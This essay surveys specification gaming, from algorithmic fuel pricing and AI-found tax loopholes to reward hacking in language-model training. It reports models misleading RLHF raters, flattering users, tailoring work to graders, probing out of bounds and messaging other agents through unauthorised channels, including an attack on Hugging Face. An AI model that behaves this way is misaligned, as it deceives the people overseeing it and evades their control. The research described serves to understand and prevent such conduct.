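German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these reports to compare stations' margins before and after they adopted the software.

No public record shows which stations adopted it, so the researchers inferred adoption from prices. They looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changes occurred within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

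Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a new and better manager might both buy the software and raise the station's earnings. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often helps stations pay for new technology. This removes the influence of individual managers, but not the influence of other changes the brand made at the same time.

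Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, summarise the results in an article with the same title. Adopting the software raised margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where every station had adopted it than where none had. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing, which is hard to explain if the software raised margins just by predicting demand better.

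Many of these numbers depend on how the researchers identified adopters. In a 2021 version, Assad and colleagues used three pricing habits instead of four. They classified 30% of stations as adopters and estimated an average increase of 9%. Where both of two competitors had adopted, the increase was 38%, or 3.2 cents per litre, almost the same as in the later version. Margins did not change where only one had adopted.

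### What the margins say about the mechanism

The German study examined different software, learning or operating in a real market, rather than a program trained in a simulator and then moved to a petrol station. It found high prices too, which supports the prediction that algorithms can soften competition but doesn't show that they do it the way Calvano's programs did.

Two findings fit that explanation. In the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as if it needed time to learn. Stations also became quicker to match a competitor's price cut but no quicker to match an increase.

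The timing is a problem, though, because *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* puts the average interval between price changes in this market at about an hour. At that rate, a station would change its price about 8,760 times a year, which is about 1% of the rounds that Calvano's programs needed. The stations' software could have learned more efficiently, trained on past data, or pooled experience from many stations, but it can't have started from scratch and needed as many rounds as Calvano's programs did.

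Other explanations are possible. Competing stations may have bought the same software, which could coordinate their prices through the shared supplier. Clark and Ershov say that nobody outside the companies can observe who bought which software, and that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company in the study. Fast price matching can also discourage undercutting without any learning, and Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in 2015. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that market data alone cannot identify the mechanism, because the data include the prices the programs charged but not how the programs would have reacted to prices nobody tried.

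Algorithmic pricing does not always raise prices either. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds evidence that prices may be lower when algorithms both set prices and bid for advertisements. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), people in a laboratory market could hand their pricing to an algorithm that colluded with copies of itself. Many did so, but they often overrode it or undercut its prices, and the experiment found only limited evidence that collusion increased.

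Whose objective the software failed to serve matters for the wider dispute. A station owner wants profit and gets it, so the measurement gap exists only for the public, which wants competitive prices while the law tests for an agreement. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that coordination without communication is generally lawful, and that the American cases brought so far involved an agreement. In one, people selling posters on Amazon agreed on prices and wrote code to carry out the agreement. Software that raises prices without an agreement meets the letter of the law, much as the circling boat met the letter of its scoring rule.

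### The tax code as code

Bruce Schneier made a general version of this argument in a Belfer Center report, *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). He expects AI systems to find and exploit flaws in social, economic and political systems, which he calls "a generalization of specification gaming". His main example is tax law. In a talk covered in *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (Schneier on Security, 2022), he described it as "a series of algorithms with inputs and outputs", with vulnerabilities called loopholes and exploits called tax avoidance strategies.

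*Shelter Check* (Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, 2022) proposed using AI to find such strategies so that Congress or the Treasury could block them. It also warned that large accounting or law firms might build the technology first, which, according to the abstract, "could be a huge, silent hit to the treasury".

The same three researchers later tested how well language models could do this (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025, *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*). They collected 36 known American tax strategies, most of them from the tax agency's public list of abusive schemes. An expert took at least nine hours to reconstruct and check each one.

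In the first strategy, a foreigner owns an asset that cost \$100 and is now worth \$20. The foreigner puts it into a trust, where its cost for tax purposes remains \$100. Later steps give an American taxpayer certain powers over part of the trust, so that the taxpayer can claim the \$80 loss. The foreigner keeps property rights worth as much as the asset. This is a measurement exploit because the tax rules record a loss that the American did not suffer, and it requires no arithmetic error.

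The researchers also wrote a broken version of each strategy by changing one step. In the trust example, they gave the powers to the foreigner instead of the American. The models then judged whether each version was "viable", meaning that a taxpayer could make a reasonable argument for it.

| Model | Working strategies judged viable (of 36) | Broken strategies judged viable (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
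| o3 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 31 |

An expert would have rejected every broken strategy. The models often invented facts that would make a strategy work, so a tax adviser relying on them would have wasted a lot of time on false leads. Blair-Stanek and colleagues call the models' performance "generally mediocre but with occasional flashes of brilliance". The best result came from o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, which produced a strategy that seems new and workable.

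These models are all more than a year old, and much stronger ones now exist, so the table is a poor guide to what current models could find. The new strategy is only one success, but it came from reading legal texts, which is closer to foresight than to blind search. TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026) reports that the researchers had predicted in 2022 that AI would manage this without the tax agency's internal data and without anyone translating the law into a program.

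Other researchers have translated parts of tax law into programs and let simulated taxpayers search them for profitable moves. A loophole found this way may exist only in the translation, just as an exploit found in a simulator may work only there.

### Judges who can be persuaded

The simulated robot hand won approval from human judges by hovering in front of its camera without grasping anything. Developers also train many language models on people's ratings, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and these models can exploit raters' mistakes in the same way.

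In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had models answer questions about long texts and write programs. People with only a few minutes per item judged whether the results were correct. After the models were trained with RLHF, people judged their work correct more often, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong results that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs.

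The researchers also trained models on actual correctness instead of predicted approval. Those models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the models' explanations were often unconvincing, and people tended to say they were unsure. This suggests that the misleading behaviour came from rewarding predicted approval, not from reinforcement learning in general. The time limit made the judges easier to fool, though raters in commercial projects also work quickly.

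In a larger 2025 experiment, Kobi Hackenburg and others studied political persuasion by AI models with about 77,000 British participants. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that worked best also tended to make their claims less accurate. This shows that accuracy can fall when persuasion is the target, although the models were not gaming their objective, since the researchers wanted them to persuade.

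Something similar happened to a product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and it later said this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The update had passed the company's tests, but the fault was easy to see once millions of people were using the model. Users would complain less about a model that made subtler errors sound convincing.

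People are also able to refuse, as the software maintainer did who turned down an agent's malicious code in July 2026.

### How institutions reinterpret their rules

A physics engine applies its rules exactly as written, even when the result is absurd, but a judge can consider what a rule was for. To pay less tax on some shares, the taxpayer in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) set up a company, moved the shares into it and dissolved it a few days later. She had followed the wording of the law on company reorganisations, but the US Supreme Court ruled against her because the reorganisation had no business purpose.

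This is a serious objection to Schneier's comparison. If courts look to a law's purpose, finding a gap in its wording is not enough. The ruling also took away a gain the taxpayer thought she already had, whereas the walker kept the score it got for sliding. But researchers who run simulations do much the same as the court when they throw out an absurd result, and in both cases somebody has to notice and check.

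Blair-Stanek and colleagues point out that many tax strategies are viable but not correct, meaning that they may avoid penalties but would fail in court. Taxpayers who use them hope that nobody will look. Suppose that such a strategy saves \$1 million, and that a taxpayer who is caught has to repay it with \$100,000 in interest. If the chance of a challenge is 5%, the expected gain is

$$0.95 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 - 0.05 \times \$100{,}000 = \$945{,}000.$$

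Ignoring advisers' fees and assuming no penalties, the strategy loses money on average only if the chance of a challenge is above 91%. To avoid penalties, a taxpayer with such a weak legal position generally has to disclose the strategy, which presumably makes a challenge more likely. Even so, reinterpretation protects tax revenue only when strategies are audited, and an AI system that produced thousands of plausible strategies could overwhelm the auditors.

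Courts are also slow. The transaction in the *Gregory* case took place in 1928, more than six years before the ruling. In Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*, Schneier contrasts such delays with how quickly a company can patch software once it knows of a flaw. He thinks institutions will need ways to close loopholes as fast as AI systems find them.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could demand a company's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of its market, an option they lack with human cartels. But the rematching results show that a program that colludes with its usual competitor may look harmless when tested against a different one.

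Governments can move quickly when prices become a political emergency. German fuel prices rose sharply after the Iran War began on 28 February 2026. Jeromin (2026) wrote in *Fuel Markets in Crisis* that parliament would probably vote on a package of measures on 26 March. From 1 April, petrol stations could raise prices only once a day, at noon, but could cut them at any time. According to the German Federal Government's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*, prices had previously changed up to 22 times a day on average, and breaking the rules can bring fines of up to €100,000. The rule was a response to fuel prices, not algorithms, but it restricted the rapid price changes that pricing software makes possible.

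The early results were disappointing. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared margins in the two weeks before and after the rule took effect. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents per litre, while diesel margins showed no clear change. The study had no comparison group because the rule applied to every station at once, and the war was disturbing the market at the same time. The increase also faded somewhat within two weeks. Still, Jung and colleagues note that such a rule could backfire by making competitors' prices more predictable, which helps firms coordinate without an agreement.

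Many stations ignored the rule at first. DPA's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026) reported in May that 2,995 of 15,240 stations had raised prices at forbidden times. The government's first evaluation, described in Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, found that prices were steadier over the day but that fuel was probably not cheaper. By 23 September, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026), the question of abolishing the rule had reached the Bundesrat, which represents the German states.

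## Training studies on whether the habit of exploiting carries over

When Calvano and colleagues paired pricing programs that had trained with different partners, the programs lost most of their extra profit because each had learned a strategy tied to its original competitor. A language model can learn a more general habit, such as looking for the program that scores its work before starting the work. If a flawed training environment rewards that habit, the model may carry it into settings that don't share the flaw.

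Simulator flaws could therefore matter even if the artifact reading is right about every exploit. A grasp that works only in a video model will fail on real robots, but training may still have strengthened whatever led the policy to try it. For this to affect real systems, training has to reward exploits fairly often, and the reward has to strengthen something broader than the particular exploit. The habit then has to survive later training and the instructions a deployed model receives.

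Most agents in the older anecdotes, such as networks that turn joint angles into movements, could not have carried a habit of exploiting bugs over to another task, because they could do only one. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on the answer. The CoastRunners boat hacked its reward but was not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward.

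A language model can also seek reward without hacking it. In one of Meinke's examples, a model notices that it could write code that just returns the answers the tests expect. It guesses that a grader would catch this, so it does the work properly. The model behaves as the designers wanted, but it might not if it thought nobody was checking.

### How training spreads traits that nobody chose

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation for how common a trait becomes during training. Let $s$ be 1 if a response shows the trait (probing the test environment, for example) and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's frequency is the average, $T = \mathbb{E}[s]$. A training update multiplies the probability of each response by some factor $\omega$, so the new average is $\mathbb{E}[\omega s]$. Probabilities must still add up to one, which means that $\omega$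 averages 1, and therefore

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

A trait spreads when the responses that show it gain probability on average, whether or not the trait itself earned the reward. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits change across generations. The full equation has a second term for traits whose measurement changes during training, such as patterns inside the network, but that term is zero for visible behaviour.

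Training can make a model probe its environment more often even if the scoring rule doesn't mention probing. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts probe the environment, and these attempts earn the reward 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. If each update multiplies an attempt's probability by $1 + 0.5(r - \bar r)$, where $r$ is its reward (1 or 0) and $\bar r$ is the current average reward, the share that probe rises to 10.9% after one update. It reaches half after about 22 updates and 90% after about 44.

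However, the equation holds for any trait and any update, so it can't predict whether a habit learned on coding tasks will appear in office work. That depends on how much an update based on one set of prompts changes the model's responses to other prompts, which researchers have to measure.

Soubki and colleagues began with a toy policy that had 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality, and they made an unrewarded trait correlate with it. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no response showed the trait to begin with, training could not amplify it.

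They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, but the model was rewarded only for correct answers. The suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. The researchers tested the models on 512 questions where every suggestion was wrong. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost all of the wrong ones.

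With four options, guessing gets a quarter of the answers right, so copying a suggestion that is right half the time doubles the score. The suggestions in the training questions thus partly gave away the answers. The models learned to copy them and kept doing so even when this led to wrong answers. But the habit carried over only to more arithmetic questions in the same format, and the models were tiny by current standards.

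### Models that learned to exploit their training

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the company's production training environments. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that training on overt reward hacking makes models more likely to misbehave on prompts unlike those in training. They suggest that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. They also warn that a reward-seeking model might try to seize control of the reward process, citing the same study and Denison's experiments on models that edited their own reward function.

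One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model in its training instructions that the exploit is acceptable. The model still earns the reward for using the exploit, but no longer disobeys its instructions by doing so. Højmark and colleagues explain that this narrows the difference between what the developers asked for and what the grader rewards. If that is why it works, the damage comes less from the exploit than from the model learning that satisfying the grader matters more than following instructions.

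Inoculation gives only partial protection. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and others on undesirable generalisation that can occur despite it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a more hopeful view of the technique. It describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour, but says it is far from certain that any of them will arise, especially if inoculation lets well-behaved motives score nearly as well.

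Højmark and colleagues also studied a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. They again trained two copies on invented documents with opposite claims about the grader and compared their behaviour. Behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average in the unmodified model, and by 86 points in the version trained to cheat.

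This is better evidence of carry-over than a trend within one training run, because it compares a model with and without the training. The tests also differed from the cheating the model had practised. However, this model was deliberately trained to cheat. Ordinary training rewards a lot of honest work along with some exploits, so its effect could be much smaller.

### Siding with the grader

In the test where finishing a coding task meant breaking a promise, the gap between the copies also grew during OpenAI's o3 run, which included no safety training. The model from late in the run broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewarded finishing. Reading that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour far more. The late model may therefore have behaved well mainly when it thought good behaviour would be rewarded.

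Promises complicate such a test, because documents about honesty could make a model more honest whatever they claim about the grader. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened, so they also used trivial coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents assigned one style to the grader and the opposite to users or developers. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 followed the grader's style more often than earlier ones.

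When the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, the model's choices changed comparatively little over the run, which suggests that later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents. The trend varied in strength across evaluations and comes from a single training run.

Højmark and colleagues also collected cases in which the model wrote down its reasoning. In one, the user asked for an odd number, but attached data described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even number. In another, the model found a grading file that checked for a certain code pattern and added the pattern to a program that didn't need it. The researchers picked these examples because they were striking. In their targeted tests, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30% to 32% of runs and aimed their final action at one in 39%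 to 42%.

Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, thinks that current models generally end up reward-seeking, but an attempt to reproduce the result on another model counts against this. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the study's method to Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this to overturn the original finding, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning of this kind doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

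### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Developers train models on a wide range of tasks partly to keep them from depending on the quirks of any one task. This should reduce narrow exploits, much as varying the friction in a simulator does, but it may encourage general ones. *Physics of RL*, a post that analyses a toy model of reinforcement learning, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

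To illustrate the reasoning with made-up numbers, suppose a model can succeed in an environment either with a trick specific to that environment or by working out what the grader checks. It starts out 1,000 times more likely to use the specific trick. Each of 100 updates increases the relative weight of a successful strategy by 10%.

With one environment, both strategies get all 100 updates, so the trick stays 1,000 times more likely. With ten environments, each trick gets only ten updates, while the general strategy still gets 100 because it works everywhere. Its weight grows by a factor of $1.1^{90}$, or about 5,300, relative to each trick's, which makes it about five times more likely than any one trick. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even when it starts out very unlikely.

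The calculation assumes that success in one environment strengthens the general strategy in all the others. If a model learns to study graders separately in mathematics and in programming, the advantage shrinks or disappears. Such carry-over is hard to predict even in simpler agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They did so because researchers lack a principled account of how an agent's training history shapes its behaviour in new environments.

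Doing what the user asked is also a general strategy, and it earns the reward wherever the grader is accurate, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over honest work. Reward-seeking gains its advantage from faulty environments, where only the reward-seeker succeeds. If 5% of environments are faulty and the two strategies do equally well in the rest, the reward-seeker earns 50 more rewards than the honest worker over 1,000 updates. If each extra reward raises its relative weight by 10%, that weight grows by a factor of about 117. Real training is much messier, and thinking about graders takes effort that could go into the task, but the example shows why a small share of bad tasks could matter in a long run. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026; lead author Teun van der Weij) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures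 make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments like these.

Adding sound environments would reduce the share of faulty ones but would not necessarily remove reward-seeking. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly predicts what an accurate grader will reward will produce the same work as an honest one. Training then has no difference in behaviour to penalise.

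### What happened in OpenAI's training runs

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched millions of records from past training and tests, including the models' written reasoning, and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that produced the models involved. Most of it was mundane, such as finding answers on public websites or in software version histories. Out-of-bounds probing also became more common during the research model's training, and some of it earned a reward, as it did in the update-time task.

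Another habit seems to have started in properly designed training. OpenAI teaches its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents in training found other ways to exchange messages when the tool was switched off, and training reinforced this. OpenAI believes the behaviour generalised from training with the tool, where cooperation is rewarded. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing restricted data, rose sharply. So a model can also carry a useful habit into a setting where it does harm, even if it has no history of exploits.

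In May, an agent in training needed a protein database that it couldn't reach, so it left a note in a shared software service asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents later found notes like this and added their own.

Meinke uses the incident to show how badly reward-seeking can generalise. Training surely never rewarded a model for breaking into Hugging Face, so in Meinke's view the agents must have worked out this behaviour from a more general pursuit of reward. In OpenAI's account, the behaviour looks closer to what the model encountered in training. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents could leave each other notes and reach the internet through the package service, so it had the opportunity to learn the early stages of what it did in July. The attack on another company went further, but it extended behaviour already present in training.

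The increases in probing within OpenAI's runs are correlations. Models become more capable as training goes on, so they may find more openings without being any more inclined to look for them. They may also be given different tasks late in a run. Researchers could separate these causes by restarting training from the same point with the faulty tasks removed and checking whether probing still increased.

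The test conditions also amplified whatever habit the models had. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. A more persistent model has more time to turn to methods it shouldn't use. Nearly all the tasks agents discussed with one another were ones no model had ever solved. Agents were more likely to join in when they had a harder task or a larger reasoning allowance, and some had far larger allowances than OpenAI's customers can use.

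### Instructions, repairs and penalties

A model with a strong habit of exploiting may still rarely act on it. The instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products could cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and a strict prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one set of impossible programming problems. Users are much better off when the habit is suppressed, but a model can follow an instruction because it accepts the limit or because it expects a grader to enforce it, and these motives might lead to different behaviour when nobody is checking.

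These motives are hard to tell apart with ordinary tests. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model had to choose between its users' preferences and a grader's. It chose the users' preferences, explaining that graders would reward this. A reward-seeking model can therefore pass a test meant to detect reward-seeking. This is one reason the researchers changed models' beliefs by training them on documents instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt.

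Repairing training environments removes the reward for exploiting them. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed, though some still get through as tasks become more complex. Agents exploited Thaman's hardened environments far less often, but they had fewer opportunities to, so this doesn't show that they had become less inclined to look for exploits. The MONA experiments are better evidence about what models learn. Models that earned no credit for setting up a later exploit didn't learn it, although the researchers tested this on the training tasks.

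OpenAI also plans to penalise misaligned behaviour more consistently during reinforcement learning and to set thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run. Penalties could make the habit less common, or they could teach a model which settings its graders watch. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence for the second possibility. In a 2025 study by Schoen and others, training against misbehaviour generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.
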